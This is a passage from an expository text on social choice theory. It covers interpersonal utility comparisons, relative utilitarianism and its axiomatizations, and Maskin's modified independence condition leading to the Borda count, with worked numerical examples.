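Keeney suggests asking an outside judge, whom he calls a benevolent dictator, to set the weights. We scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and ask the judge whether raising person 1 or person 2 from 0 to 1 would be better. If the judge chooses person 1, we ask what smaller rise for person 1 would be just as good as the full rise for person 2. An answer of 0.25 means that person 2's weight is a quarter of person 1's. If the weights must add up to 1, they are 0.8 and 0.2.

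The judge may need only rough comparisons between people. Suppose the judge weights the first four kindergarten children equally. In the severe profile, x gives those four a total of 4 points more than y but gives the fifth child 99 fewer, so y wins unless the fifth child's weight is less than 4/99, or about 4 per cent, of another child's. In the mild profile, x wins unless her weight is more than four times another child's. The judge can therefore settle both cases while being very unsure about the exact weights. In 1970 Sen studied such approximate comparisons, which he called *partial comparability*.

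If there is no outside judge, Keeney proposes that the group agree on the weights, though he accepts that it may fail to. People who stand to gain from a decision also have a reason to exaggerate their own weights.

Another way to compare intensities is to imagine being in other people's places. In 1953 Harsanyi described an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming anyone in society and would take on that person's tastes as well as circumstances. Suppose one person mildly prefers fish to meat and another strongly dislikes fish. The observer would probably choose a society that eats meat. If the observer maximises expected utility and adopts each person's own utilities in that person's place, the observer will rank societies by the average of everyone's utilities.

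But two observers might make different comparisons, for instance because they have different attitudes to risk. Harsanyi replied that the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so observers who know enough about a person's biology, history and surroundings should all evaluate being that person in the same way. But we may be able to explain why someone dislikes fish without knowing how her dislike compares with someone else's enjoyment. If observers do disagree, society has to combine their judgments. d'Aspremont reports that Elisha Pazner applied conditions like Arrow's to this problem and found that one observer must be a dictator.

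Rawls avoided comparing people's satisfaction by comparing their shares of goods such as liberties, opportunities and income. These shares can identify the worst-off, but they can't show whose preferences are stronger, because Rawls deliberately left out how strongly people want things.

We might also infer comparisons from behaviour. d'Aspremont discusses several proposals:

- *The cost of voting.* Robert Dahl suggested measuring how strongly people feel by what they are willing to give up in order to vote. This requires knowing how much voting costs each of them in welfare.
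- *Noticeable differences.* Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz counted how many distinguishable steps of preference lie between two alternatives and treated every step as equally important for everyone.
- *Social statistics.* Julian Simon proposed using evidence such as suicide rates to compare groups.

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave a counterexample to counting steps. One voter divides a hundred candidates into those who support a cause and those who oppose it, and is indifferent within each group. Another voter ranks all hundred. The first voter prefers candidate A1 to A2, with one step between them, while the second ranks A2 first and A1 last, 99 steps apart. The second voter would therefore prevail, although the first may care far more. Yew-Kwang Ng replied that people's thresholds for various feelings are nearly the same. This might justify counting steps of pleasure or pain, but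 not the first voter's step, which is about a cause.

All these methods assume that people are alike in some respect that behaviour doesn't reveal. d'Aspremont points out that we face much the same difficulty when we compare one person's utilities at different times, which suggests that demanding certainty would rule out too much. The difficulty may also depend on what we think welfare is. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), Daniel Hausman used the difficulty to argue against the theory that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. If welfare instead includes things like pain and health, the fact that the fifth child is dying is direct evidence that she loses more than a child who misses one toy.

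### Does the impossibility need a moral assumption?

Sen's impossibility theorem assumes that a rule's output stays the same when each person's welfare numbers are rescaled separately. Nebel argues that the lack of comparisons between people doesn't justify this assumption. Morreau and Weymark added scales to a rule's input, while Nebel removes the numbers and lets a rule use amounts of welfare directly.

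Without numbers there is no unit to change, so if the fifth child's utility differences all grow a hundredfold, everything really matters a hundred times as much to her. Rescaling invariance is then the moral claim that society must ignore this change, and it needs a moral defence.

A rule that is inconsistent with the claim can avoid a dictator without comparing welfare between people. For each person, it uses a fixed amount of that person's welfare as a standard. It divides each person's gain or loss from having x instead of y by her own standard, adds the results, and ranks x above y if the sum is positive. This rule satisfies strong Pareto and independence. To show that such standards need not be natural units, Nebel compares them to the constants in physical laws, an idea he had already used in *Utils and Shmutils*. For example, a radioactive substance has a half-life, but this doesn't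 make the half-life a natural unit of time.

Nebel considers two main defences of invariance. The first is that nobody could tell whether all of a person's gains and losses had doubled, so a rule that responded to the doubling might make the correct social ranking unknowable. He replies that we could still know parts of the ranking, such as those implied by strong Pareto, and that moral judgments about particular cases may be evidence about people's welfare. The second defence is that a doubling nobody could detect wouldn't be a real change. Nebel replies that two possibilities can differ even if we can't tell which is actual. He concedes that rules without special standards are simpler, and that this counts in their favour.

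His argument also weakens the case for utilitarianism based on comparable differences, because that case also uses an invariance condition. Nebel shows that utilitarianism follows without such a condition from strong Pareto and a stronger form of equal treatment, which says that it doesn't matter who receives which gain or loss. But as he says, assuming this stronger form is close to assuming utilitarianism, since a rule that gives priority to the worse-off would violate it.

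The rule with personal standards also leaves fairness undefined. If we make child 1's standard a million times smaller, each of her gains counts a million times as much. The rule still satisfies non-dictatorship, because large enough losses to the others could outweigh her gains. Yet without comparisons between people, we can't say that the new standards favour her or that the old ones treated the children equally.

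According to *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023), the claim that social choice requires comparisons of welfare is false on a narrow reading, but the current state of the field supports it on a broader one. Nebel's rule fits this assessment because it doesn't compare people's welfare but still requires someone to decide how much of one person's welfare should count the same as a given amount of another's.

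## Can each person's utilities be rescaled to a common range instead?

Nebel's rule requires someone to choose a standard amount of welfare for each person. *Relative utilitarianism*, the stretching rule of earlier sections, instead measures each person's gains and losses against the difference in utility between her worst and best alternatives. It sets the utility of her worst alternative to 0 and her best to 1, then ranks the alternatives by the sum of everyone's utilities. Someone who is indifferent among all the alternatives has a utility of 0 for each.

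To rescale a utility, we subtract the person's lowest utility and divide by the distance from her lowest to her highest.

| | x | y | z | x, rescaled | y, rescaled | z, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Person 2 | −3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 29 | 11 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1 |

In the original numbers, x has the highest total, but only because person 1's arbitrary scale runs up to 50. After rescaling, y comes first. The rule needs only people's preferences over lotteries. It satisfies strong Pareto, treats people equally and gives society a vNM preference.

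Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, explain what differences on this scale measure. Person 1's gain of 0.6 when society moves from y to x means that the move is worth as much to her as a rise of 60 percentage points in her chance of getting her best alternative rather than her worst.

### How a third alternative can reverse the result

The rule violates independence, as Brandl and Brandt's two-person example showed earlier. Person 1's utilities for x, y and z are 1, t and 0, and person 2's are 1/3, 1 and 0. Raising t from 0 to 1/2 switches society's preference from x to y.

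Person 1 gains 1 − t from having x instead of y, and person 2 loses 2/3, so the result reverses when t passes 1/3. Changing t affects only which lotteries between x and z person 1 would accept in place of y, and she still prefers x to y. If z didn't exist, each person's gap between x and y would be 1, and the two alternatives would tie for any t.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, treat this kind of dependence as unavoidable. They open by quoting an argument that we can learn whether one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x only by looking at how both compare x and y with other alternatives. A rule that uses this information must violate pairwise independence.

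### Independence of redundant alternatives

Dhillon and Mertens keep a weaker condition. An alternative is *redundant* relative to a set if there is a lottery over the set that everyone finds exactly as good as that alternative. *Independence of redundant alternatives* requires that if everything outside a set is redundant, the social preference over the set does not depend on how people feel about anything outside it.

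Suppose x gives two people utilities of 1 and 0, y gives them 0 and 1, and z gives them 0 and 0. A fourth alternative, w, gives them 0.5 and 0.3. Both are indifferent between w and a lottery that yields x with probability 0.5, y with probability 0.3 and z with probability 0.2, so w is redundant. If their utilities for w change to 0.2 and 0.6, w is still redundant because both are indifferent between it and another lottery over x, y and z. Society's preferences over x, y and z must therefore stay the same.

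Relative utilitarianism satisfies this condition because no lottery is better for a person than its best prize or worse than its worst. If every alternative outside a set is redundant, the set therefore contains something as good as each person's best alternative and something as bad as her worst, so the outside alternatives don't affect how her utilities are rescaled. The condition doesn't apply to the reversal in Brandl and Brandt's example because z is not redundant. It gives person 2 a utility of 0, while every lottery over x and y gives her at least 1/3.

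The other conditions include equal treatment, continuity, a weak form of positive response to changes in people's preferences (*monotonicity*), and *individualism*, which requires society to be totally indifferent if everyone is. *Non-triviality* excludes rules that always declare ties, and *no ill will* excludes rules that count people's wishes against them. Dhillon and Mertens prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule for vNM preferences that satisfies all the conditions. They say the main change from Arrow's conditions is that social preferences no longer have to ignore changes in intensity. According to Peitler and Schlag, the theorem leaves open what happens when some people have identical or exactly opposite preferences.

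The continuity condition is complicated because Chichilnisky's theorem rules out the simple version. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, point out that the theorem that assumes this condition fails without it, because a person's weight could then depend on how many others have the same preferences. For example, a rule could count n people with identical preferences as n² people. Two such people would count as four, but if one of them slightly changed her view of one alternative, they would count as two.

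### Where the equal weights come from

Börgers and Choo give a simpler proof for a narrower domain. They begin with Harsanyi's theorem, which makes society's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities but lets the weights change from profile to profile. A social planner could give almost no weight to people with "bad taste", or extra weight to people whose preferences are unusual. Three conditions exclude such rules:

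- *Separability*: the relative weight of two people depends only on their own preferences.
- *Invariance*: the weights stay the same when one person changes her mind about an alternative that is redundant both before and after the change.
- *Equal treatment*: people's identities don't affect their weights.

With at least three people, separability implies that each person's weight depends only on her own preference. The ratio of person 1's weight to person 2's equals the ratio of 1's to 3's divided by the ratio of 2's to 3's. If we hold person 3's preference fixed, the numerator depends only on person 1's preference and the denominator only on person 2's. A person therefore can't get extra weight for having an unusual preference, because whether a preference is unusual depends on what other people want.

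To show that the weight doesn't depend on the person's own preference either, Börgers and Choo change one preference into another in small steps. In the example below with four alternatives, each row after the first changes the utility of one alternative.

| Step | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Raise b | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Lower c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower a | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
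| Raise d | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

At every step, some other alternative stays at 1 and another at 0. Suppose everyone else is indifferent among these two and the alternative that changes. Then the changing alternative is always as good for everyone as some lottery between the other two, so it is redundant, and invariance keeps the weights fixed. Separability implies that the person's weight also stays fixed when other people have different preferences. Each person therefore has a constant weight, and equal treatment makes all the weights equal.

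The proof requires more than six times as many alternatives as people, and it excludes profiles in which two people have the same preference. Börgers and Choo find the large number of alternatives reasonable, since there are probably more possible income tax codes than citizens of the United States. They leave open whether a natural set of conditions works for all vNM profiles. They present their conditions as a description of how a planner might choose, without arguing that a planner should choose that way. Anyone who uses the theorem to defend the rule therefore has to defend the conditions separately.

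Dhillon had tried to avoid continuity altogether in *Extended paretian rules and relative utilitarianism* (1998), which derives the rule from equal treatment, a weak independence condition and an "extended Pareto" condition that relates a group's preference to those of its subgroups. In *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, Börgers and Choo (2017) refute one of the theorems used in the derivation. Their counterexample works even with a restriction on profiles that Dhillon confirmed was missing from the 1998 paper. Karni and Weymark report that it is still unknown whether Dhillon's final result is correct.

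### People who disagree about the facts

Brandl (2020), *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, extends the rule to people who assign different probabilities to the states of the world. Society averages their beliefs and adds their 0–1 utilities, leaving out anyone who is totally indifferent.

In Brandl's example, option f yields a in state 1 and b in state 2, while option g yields c in both states. The last row applies the rule.

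| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Expected utility of f | Expected utility of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Person 2 | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Society | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |

Society prefers g, although person 2 prefers f and person 1 is indifferent. The ordinary strong Pareto condition would require society to prefer f. But person 1 likes f as much as g because she expects a, and person 2 prefers f because she expects b. If they agreed on any probability for state 1 between 20 and 90 per cent, both would prefer g.

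A 1995 theorem by Mongin, which Brandl recounts, also gives a formal reason to weaken the Pareto condition. If society must maximise expected utility and follow every unanimous preference, its preference must be identical to one person's unless everyone shares the same beliefs or the same utilities. Brandl's main condition therefore applies only to options for which differences in belief are irrelevant. Suppose society is indifferent between two such options while one person is indifferent among all options. If that person comes to prefer one of the two, the condition requires society to prefer it as well.

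Brandl adds a version of independence of redundant alternatives, continuity, equal treatment, individualism and a condition that prevents anyone from imposing her belief on society. With at least three people and four outcomes, these conditions imply the averaging rule except at profiles where everyone has the same utility function or its exact opposite. At those profiles, a rule could make society indifferent between all options and still satisfy all the conditions. If everyone has the same beliefs, Brandl's proof also gives a new derivation of relative utilitarianism for lotteries, with stronger monotonicity and continuity conditions than those of Dhillon and Mertens.

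### The best and worst of what?

The range from 0 to 1 depends on which alternatives we include. Peitler and Schlag distinguish the *menu*, which contains the alternatives that are currently feasible, from the larger set of everything that could be on a menu in the same setting. They then separate two requirements that Arrow's framework combines:

- *Independence of what is off the menu*: society's preferences over the menu depend only on people's preferences over the menu.
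- *Menu independence*: removing alternatives from the menu doesn't change society's preferences over those that remain.

The two requirements together imply pairwise independence, because we can shrink the menu to any two alternatives and then ignore preferences over everything else. No rule satisfies both requirements along with strong Pareto, equal treatment and the vNM axioms for society. Peitler and Schlag therefore keep one requirement in full and relax the other.

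They relax it using *comparable* alternatives. An alternative is comparable to a set if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the set. The lottery can differ from person to person, whereas for a redundant alternative the same lottery must work for everyone. If x gives two people utilities of 1 and 0, and y gives them 0 and 1, then an alternative that gives them 0.8 each is comparable to x and y. It isn't redundant, because the two people's utilities add up to 1.6, while in any lottery between x and y they add up to 1.

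| | Menu-contingent utilitarianism | Setting-contingent utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement kept in full | Independence of what is off the menu | Menu independence |
| Relaxed requirement | Removing an alternative changes nothing if it is comparable to what remains | Preferences over an off-menu alternative don't matter if it is comparable to the others |
| What 0 and 1 stand for | Each person's worst and best on the menu | Each person's worst and best of everything possible |

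Peitler and Schlag prove that the rule in each column is the only one that satisfies that column's two requirements together with strong Pareto, equal treatment and the vNM axioms for society. Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n people.

The main idea of the proof is to add *polar* alternatives, each of which is best for one person and worst for everyone else. For two people, let e have utilities of 1 and 0, and f utilities of 0 and 1. If the menu contains only e and f, equal treatment makes them tie, because exchanging the people has the same effect as exchanging the alternatives. If we then add the original menu, and its utilities also run from 0 to 1, everything on it is comparable to e and f, so e and f still tie. By Harsanyi's theorem, society's utility is a weighted sum, and e and f can tie only if the two weights are equal. We can then remove e and f without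 changing anything, because they are comparable to the original menu.

This argument doesn't work when there are too few alternatives. With n people and at most 2n alternatives, each alternative could be someone's unique best or unique worst, so none is comparable to the rest and the relaxed requirement has no effect. With five people, the theorems hold if there are at least 14 possible alternatives and fail if there are 10 or fewer.

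Replacing "comparable" with "redundant" in Peitler and Schlag's independence condition would allow other rules. One of their counterexamples adds 1 to each person's utility, finds the lottery where the product of the resulting numbers is highest, and uses each person's number at that lottery as her weight. Suppose x and y again give two people utilities of 1, 0 and 0, 1, and a third alternative, w, gives them 0.5 and 0.5. The highest product is 1.5 × 1.5, so the weights are equal and x and y tie. If the utilities of w change to 0.6 and 1, the highest product is 1.6 × 2, and y beats x by 2 to 1.6. Independence of redundant alternatives permits the ranking of x and y to change because the new w isn't redundant, but Peitler and Schlag's condition forbids it because w is comparable to x and y. Dhillon and Mertens use the weaker condition, independence of redundant alternatives, and need their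 other conditions to exclude such rules.

### A case where the two rules disagree

Peitler and Schlag consider a firm with no production costs that sells to students and adults. It charges students $20 and adults $35 if it may set different prices, and $30 to everyone if it may not. They measure each group's benefit by its consumer surplus, which is how much more than the price its buyers would have been willing to pay.

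| | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus with separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 |
| Surplus with one price | $2,500 | $80,000 |
| Surplus if the good were free | $40,000 | $245,000 |
| Rescaled utility with separate prices | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rescaled utility with one price | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The last two rows use the setting-contingent scale, on which 1 is a free good and 0 is a price so high that the group buys nothing. Suppose 40 of the 100 customers are students and the group surpluses are as shown. Separate prices then have a total utility of 25 and a single price about 22, so the setting-contingent rule favours separate prices.

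Under the menu-contingent rule, only the two policies count, so each student has a utility of 1 for separate prices and 0 for a single price, and each adult has the reverse. The single price therefore wins by 60 to 40. The two rules disagree whenever students make up between about 29 and 50 per cent of the customers. Adding up surplus in dollars also favours the single price, but as Peitler and Schlag point out, the students are then worse off unless the adults actually compensate them.

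On any menu of two alternatives, the menu-contingent rule is majority voting, so it ignores intensities. If only x and y were feasible, it would choose x in both the mild and the severe kindergarten profiles. A society that used it for a series of pairwise choices could also end up in a Condorcet cycle, even though its preferences over each menu are transitive. Peitler and Schlag recommend the setting-contingent rule for public policy, partly because governments often decide whether to adopt policies one at a time. They recommend the menu-contingent rule for bargaining, where a fair compromise should disregard outcomes that somebody would never accept.

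They also warn that a planner who can choose the context for each decision could justify almost anything, so they advise using only these two rules. The rules don't fully solve the problem, because someone still has to decide what is possible. Suppose only 30 of the 100 customers are students. On the scale above, a single price gives the students a total loss of about 5.6 and the adults a total gain of about 5.4, so separate prices win narrowly. If we exclude prices above $35, which the firm wouldn't charge anyone under either policy, the loss is about 5.7 and the gain is about 7.1, so the single price wins.

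### Equal ranges and unequal stakes

Relative utilitarianism gives everyone the same utility range, however much is at stake for them. Suppose three neighbours must choose between two paints, x and y, for a shared hallway. Two of them slightly prefer the colour of x, but x would send the third to hospital. If these are the only alternatives, x wins by 2 to 1.

A defender of the setting-contingent rule can reply that we left out relevant possibilities. If we include outcomes in which each of the first two neighbours goes to hospital, their preference for x over y shrinks to perhaps 0.01 each, and y wins. But this reply also assumes that the difference between being in hospital and having the best paint matters equally for all three. Karni and Weymark openly accept this kind of assumption as a moral judgment. They treat people as having equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not",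 and cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who thought that such an assumption rests on ethical principle, not scientific demonstration.

Their derivation shows how much this judgment contributes. They add one condition to Harsanyi's: if two people have opposite preferences between two lotteries, equally strong on the 0–1 scale, and everyone else is indifferent, then society is indifferent. If the strength is s and the two people have weights v and w, then sv must equal sw, so the weights are equal. This argument needs only one profile and no independence condition, provided that for each person there are two lotteries between which only she has a preference. But anyone who thinks one of the two people has more at stake will reject the condition.

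Giving everyone the same range can also produce odd results when one person's preferences change. Suppose someone is terrified of z, so her utilities for x, y and z are 1, 0.99 and 0. If she overcomes her fear and comes to like z as much as y, her utilities become 1, 0 and 0. Her influence on the choice between x and y is now a hundred times as great, although she may care no more about that choice than before.

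Part of this objection applies to every rule that uses only preferences. If two people have exactly opposite preferences, a rule that treats people and alternatives equally can't favour the person with more at stake, because nothing in their preferences shows who that is. Taking the stakes into account requires other evidence about people's welfare.

### Alternatives that nobody would choose

Even an alternative that everyone ranks last can change the result. Suppose person 1 prefers x to y and two others prefer y to x. With only these alternatives, y wins by 2 to 1. We now add d, which all three rank last.

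| | x | y | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Persons 2 and 3, each | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0 |

Now x wins. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, note that Arrow called the 0–1 rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because such additions can affect it. They propose setting each person's unit equal to the range of her utilities over the *Pareto frontier*, the set of lotteries that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. In the example, the frontier contains only x, y and the lotteries between them. Each person's gap between x and y is therefore 1, and y wins by 2 to 1 with or without d.

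Their aim is to measure how far an alternative falls short of the best one. An alternative's *social inefficiency* is the difference between its total utility and the highest possible total, divided by the number of people. Here x has an inefficiency of 1/3 and y has an inefficiency of 0. They prove that, up to a common unit, this is the only measure that satisfies six conditions:

- It respects the Pareto principle.
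- It treats people equally.
- The inefficiency of a lottery is the average of the inefficiencies of its possible results.
- It satisfies a numerical version of independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Relative inefficiencies stay the same if we combine several copies of a society.
- Some feasible option always has an inefficiency of 0.

Gonczarowski and Segev apply the measure to a common method of allocating objects without money, in which people choose in random order. In the worst case, no other method that relies on truthful rankings can reduce the inefficiency by more than 28 per cent.

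Ignoring dominated alternatives can discard information about preference intensities. In the hallway, suppose the only alternative to x and y is a fire that all three neighbours rank last. Including the fire would show that the first two hardly care about the paint, but the frontier scale excludes it, so x is still chosen. The same happens in the severe kindergarten profile, where everyone ranks z last. Whether d should affect the ranking of x and y depends on whether we regard it as a distraction or as evidence of intensity. The frontier scale excludes d even when it would reveal a very unequal conflict, and adding an undominated alternative can still change the scale.

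### Adding up by district

A society might want to combine preferences in stages. *Representative consistency* requires that applying the rule to everyone directly gives the same result as first applying it within each district, replacing each person's preference with their district's social preference, and then applying the rule to everyone. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* proves that, with at least three alternatives, no rule for vNM preferences satisfies representative consistency, weak Pareto and equal treatment of both people and alternatives.

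Relative utilitarianism fails in an example with three people. Person 1 has a utility of 1 for x, 0.5 for z and 0 for y, person 2 is indifferent between all the alternatives, and person 3's preference is the reverse of person 1's.

| Districts | Preferences in the final step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | Person 1's, indifference, person 3's | All tie |
| 1 and 2 together, 3 alone | Person 1's twice, person 3's once | x first |
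| 1 alone, 2 and 3 together | Person 1's once, person 3's twice | y first |

Person 2 has no preference, but whoever draws the boundaries can double either neighbour's influence by grouping her with that neighbour. A district's preference does not show how strongly its members feel overall, so a district with one indifferent member looks the same as one in which both care.

Strong Pareto conflicts with representative consistency even without equal treatment. Let P and Q be two preferences that are neither the same nor opposite, and let N be the social preference of persons 2 and 3 when person 2 has P and person 3 has Q.

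1. If person 1 is totally indifferent, society has preference N, as we can see by putting persons 2 and 3 in one district. If we put persons 1 and 2 together instead, their district has preference P. Society must therefore also have preference N when the three people have P, P and Q.
2. Starting from P, P and Q, we can put persons 2 and 3 in one district. The final step then combines P, N and N, and the result must again be N.
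3. Strong Pareto makes N respond to Q wherever P is indifferent, so N is neither P nor its reverse. There are therefore two lotteries between which N is indifferent and P is not. Person 1 has a preference between them and the other two are indifferent, so strong Pareto requires society to side with person 1. But N is indifferent.

Relative utilitarianism is still consistent in a weaker sense. If p has a higher total utility than q in every district, it also has a higher total utility in society as a whole. The rule would also give the same result wherever the district boundaries were drawn if each district reported its members' total utilities without rescaling those totals. But the totals contain more information than the district's social preference, so this solution gives up the idea that a district can act as a single person with a vNM preference.

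## Can ranked or rated ballots carry intensities?

The rules discussed so far assume that we already know everyone's utilities. An election has only ballots, and on most ballots voters rank the candidates or give each one a score. A ranking doesn't include intensities, but we may be able to infer something about them from it. Score ballots let voters state intensities directly, and their advocates often claim that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply.

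### Counting the candidates in between

*A modified version of Arrow’s IIA condition* (Maskin, 2020) proposes a weaker form of pairwise independence called *modified independence*. It requires society to rank x and y the same way in two profiles if each voter ranks them the same way in both, with the same number of alternatives between them. The social ranking of x and y may therefore depend on how many alternatives each voter places between them, but not on which alternatives those are or how the voter ranks everything else.

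Maskin argues that this number is evidence of intensity. Suppose a voter has utilities of 100, 60 and 0 for three alternatives, and before seeing her ranking we think she is equally likely to attach these numbers to x, y and z in any order. We then learn she prefers x to y. If z is between them, the gap from x to y is 100. If z is last, the gap is 40, and if z is first, it is 60, so the average gap when z is not in between is 50. Whatever the three numbers are, the two smaller gaps add up to the large one, so the average gap is always twice as large when z is in between.

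The argument assumes we have no prior information that distinguishes the alternatives. Maskin defends this assumption for a society that adopts its voting rule long before it knows which alternatives it will face.

The Borda count uses this evidence. In Maskin's example, restated here for 100 voters, a candidate gets 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second.

| | First profile | Second profile |
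|---|---|---|
| 45 voters | x z y | x y z |
| 55 voters | y x z | y x z |
| Points for x | 145 | 145 |
| Points for y | 110 | 155 |
| Points for z | 45 | 0 |

No voter changes her ranking of x and y, yet x wins the first election and y the second, so the Borda count violates pairwise independence. It satisfies modified independence because a voter who places k candidates between x and y always gives the one she prefers k + 1 more points than the other. In the first profile, the 45 supporters of x place z between x and y, so their preference counts as twice as strong as it would if they ranked y directly below x.

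Modified independence still excludes many common rules. In another of Maskin's examples, based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 per cent of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 25 per cent rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump, and 35 per cent rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio. Plurality voting elects the candidate with the most first places, so Trump wins with 40 per cent, although 60 per cent prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would win with 60 per cent. Nobody places Rubio between the other two in either case, so modified independence requires the same ranking of Kasich and Trump in both, and plurality voting violates it. The Borda count puts Kasich 20 points ahead of Trump per 100 voters in both cases. A similar example shows that runoff voting also violates modified independence.

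### How far the condition leads to Borda's rule

Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified independence together with these conditions:

- The rule handles every profile of strict rankings, and it treats all voters and all candidates equally.
- It is continuous, which here means that if society ranks x at least as high as y in each of a series of profiles, it also does so in the profile they approach.
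- *Positive responsiveness*: if x rises relative to y on some ballots, x doesn't fall relative to y in the social ranking, and if the two were tied and a positive share of voters switch from y to x, x moves ahead.
- *Ranking consistency*: if several separate groups of voters would each produce the same strict social ranking, the candidate at the top of it also comes first when the groups vote together.

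He doesn't need to assume the Pareto principle or the absence of a dictator, since both follow. His proof treats the electorate as a continuum, in which only the share of voters with each ranking matters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite electorates by adding a condition that the rule should not be too sensitive to small changes in voters' preferences.

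The Condorcet cycle shows why the steps count equally. Suppose a third of the voters have each of the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy. Replacing x with y, y with z and z with x only changes which voters have which ranking. If society preferred x to y, equal treatment would therefore require it to prefer y to z and z to x as well, which would be a cycle, so x and y must tie. Two thirds of the voters place x directly above y, and the remaining third place y two places above x, so one voter's two-step preference must balance two voters' one-step preferences. Maskin breaks down every other profile in which x and y have equal Borda scores into symmetrical pieces like this one, then combines them using ranking consistency and continuity.

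This balance is a comparison between people. Maskin acknowledges this and observes that such comparisons are not stated in any of his conditions and arise only when the conditions are combined. Equal treatment of voters contributes most to the comparison. It gives each voter the same scale, as rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 does, although we don't know whether each has the same amount at stake.

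With more than three candidates, the evidence no longer supports equal steps in general. Suppose voters typically regard two candidates as good and two as bad, with utilities of 100, 90, 10 and 0. The average gap is about 33 between neighbours in the ranking, 90 between candidates two places apart and 100 between those three places apart, but the Borda count treats these gaps as if they were in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3. The step from second to third place is also eight times as large as each of the other steps. Someone who knew this about the electorate would want to use the candidates' positions as well as the number of places between them, but modified independence does not allow this.

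Ranking consistency is essential for three candidates. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) constructs rules that satisfy modified independence, equal treatment of voters and candidates, weak Pareto and a form of positive responsiveness, but can reverse the Borda result. One rule puts xyz, yzx and zxy ballots in one group and xzy, zyx and yxz ballots in another. It multiplies each ballot's Borda points by the sum of 2 and its group's share of the electorate, so ballots in the larger group count for slightly more.

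In Gendler's example, 19 of 31 voters place x one place above y, 8 place y two places above x, and 4 place y one place above x. By the Borda count, y wins by 8 × 2 + 4 − 19 = 1 point. The 19 and the 8 belong to the first group, because only its rankings place x one place above y or y two places above x. These 27 voters put x ahead by 3 points, and the rule multiplies this lead by 2 + 27/31 to get about 8.61. The other 4 put y ahead by 4 points, and the rule multiplies that lead by 2 + 4/31 to get about 8.52, so x wins. The rule obeys modified independence because a ballot's group can be identified from the order of x and y and the number of candidates between them. It must violate ranking consistency, at least for a continuum of voters, since it meets all of Maskin's other conditions there.

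With four candidates, the number ranked between two candidates no longer reveals a ballot's full circular order, and no construction of this kind can work. Gendler (2025), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that with more than three candidates and finitely many voters, only the Borda count, its exact reverse and the null rule satisfy modified independence and treat voters and candidates equally. This list resembles Wilson's, with the Borda count in place of a dictator. Adding weak Pareto leaves only the Borda count. Deriving the Borda count in these elections therefore doesn't require ranking consistency, which makes the case for Borda considerably stronger for anyone who accepts modified independence.

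### Ranking one's own preferences by strength

A ballot could also ask voters to compare the strengths of their own preferences. *Intensity-Efficient and Intensity-Positional Allocations* (Gerasimou, 2020) studies people who can say whether their preference for apples over berries is stronger than their preference for pears over grapes, but not by how much. Each person ranks all pairs of alternatives by the strength of her preference between them. This requires less precision than a cardinal preference but provides much more detail than an ordinary ranking. With four alternatives, there are 24 strict rankings of the alternatives, while Gerasimou counts 384 strict rankings of intensities.

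Gerasimou assumes that if one person ranks a pair higher in her list of intensities than another person ranks a pair in his, her preference is stronger. The assumption gives everyone's list equal standing, and it can conflict with a comparison of utility differences. In one of his examples, the first person has utilities of 53, 38 and 9 for three goods, and the second has 46, 33 and 21. The gap between the first two goods is larger for the first person (15) than for the second (13). But it is the smallest of the first person's three gaps and the second smallest of the second person's, so the assumption implies that the second person's preference is stronger.

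Gerasimou uses these lists to give each good an *intensity-rank score*, which extends the Borda score. The weakest preference in a person's list has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. A good's score is the highest rank of any preference for it over something else. He uses the scores to divide goods among people, but we can also apply them to the kindergarten.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
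| Children 1 to 4, each | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Child 5, mild profile | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Child 5, severe profile | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total, mild profile | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| Total, severe profile | 13 | 11 | 0 |

Unlike rankings, the scores distinguish the two profiles. But x still wins in both, because the fifth child's loss shrinks from 99 points to 2, while each other child's gain stays at 1 point. A list of intensities can show that one preference is stronger than another, but not that it is much stronger.

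Comparing intensities in this way can also produce cycles. Gerasimou considers allocations that give each person one good. One allocation beats another if, whenever two people's goods are swapped between the two allocations, the first gives the good that both people prefer to whoever prefers it more. With three people and three goods, some allocation is always unbeaten among those that satisfy the Pareto principle, but with four of each, every allocation may be beaten by another.

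### The evidence depends on who stands

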